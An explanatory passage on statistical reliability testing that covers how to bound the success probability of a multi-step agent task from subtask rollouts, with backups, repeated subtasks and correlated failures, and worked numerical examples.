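Combining the data is a bad idea when they clearly disagree. In another example, the subsystem tests of a reactor's cooling system imply a failure probability of about 0.00015, so a series of 500 full-system tests should produce a failure less than one time in ten. In the example, it produced five. The combined estimate of the failure probability is 0.004, most of it attributed to a valve whose estimated reliability drops to 0.938 even though it passed 99 of 100 tests. A valve that unreliable would pass at least 99 of 100 tests only about 1% of the time. It is more likely that the model is wrong, and a tester with results like these should look for the missing cause before calculating any bound.

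### Branching plans, repeated subtasks and dependent failures

If a plan branches, so that the agent takes one of several routes depending on what it sees, the product formula doesn't apply, because the task's success probability is an average over those routes. A cautious tester can instead calculate a lower bound for a chain in which the agent must complete every subtask in the plan. This bound is also valid for the plan if no route uses a subtask more than once, because each route is then at least as likely to succeed as the chain.

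That bound does not account for backups, where the agent tries another policy after the first one fails. For systems of backup parts, Harris and Soms found exact limits only for certain combinations of failures and used approximations for the rest. Michalowicz's rule can be very generous. In one example, three alternative parts had 0, 2 and 1 failures in 10, 20 and 30 tests. The rule counts these 60 tests as 1,192.5 failure-free tests of the system, which gives a 90% bound of 0.998. It assumes that the parts fail independently, but the paired language-model agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' work did not.

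Repeated subtasks need more rollouts. If a task uses the same door-opening policy three times, each virtual run uses three of that policy's rollouts. Michalowicz notes that using a part n times divides its number of equivalent tests by n. A policy that must succeed three times in a row with probability 0.95 needs p³ ≥ 0.95, and showing this takes 176 rollouts without a failure, instead of the 59 needed for a single use. When a task also includes other subtasks, the tester can divide the repeated policy's rollouts between its uses and treat each group as a separate subtask.

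Subtasks that face the same weather or the same mission may tend to fail together during the task. If each still fails as often as in its own test, the task's failure probability is at most the sum of the subtasks' failure probabilities, q₁ + … + q_k. The probability that every subtask succeeds in all n of its test rollouts is at most e^(−n(q₁ + … + q_k)), so after such a result the sum is at most 3.00/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the task succeeds with probability at least 0.95 then takes 60 rollouts per subtask, instead of the 59 needed when failures are independent. The tests themselves still have to be independent, with conditions drawn separately for every rollout.

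Dependence through the handover is harder to deal with because it changes how often a subtask fails, so multiplying the separate success rates no longer gives the success rate of the whole task. The tester needs either one of the earlier remedies (a bound for every entry state, or rollouts that start from the real handover) or full-task runs.
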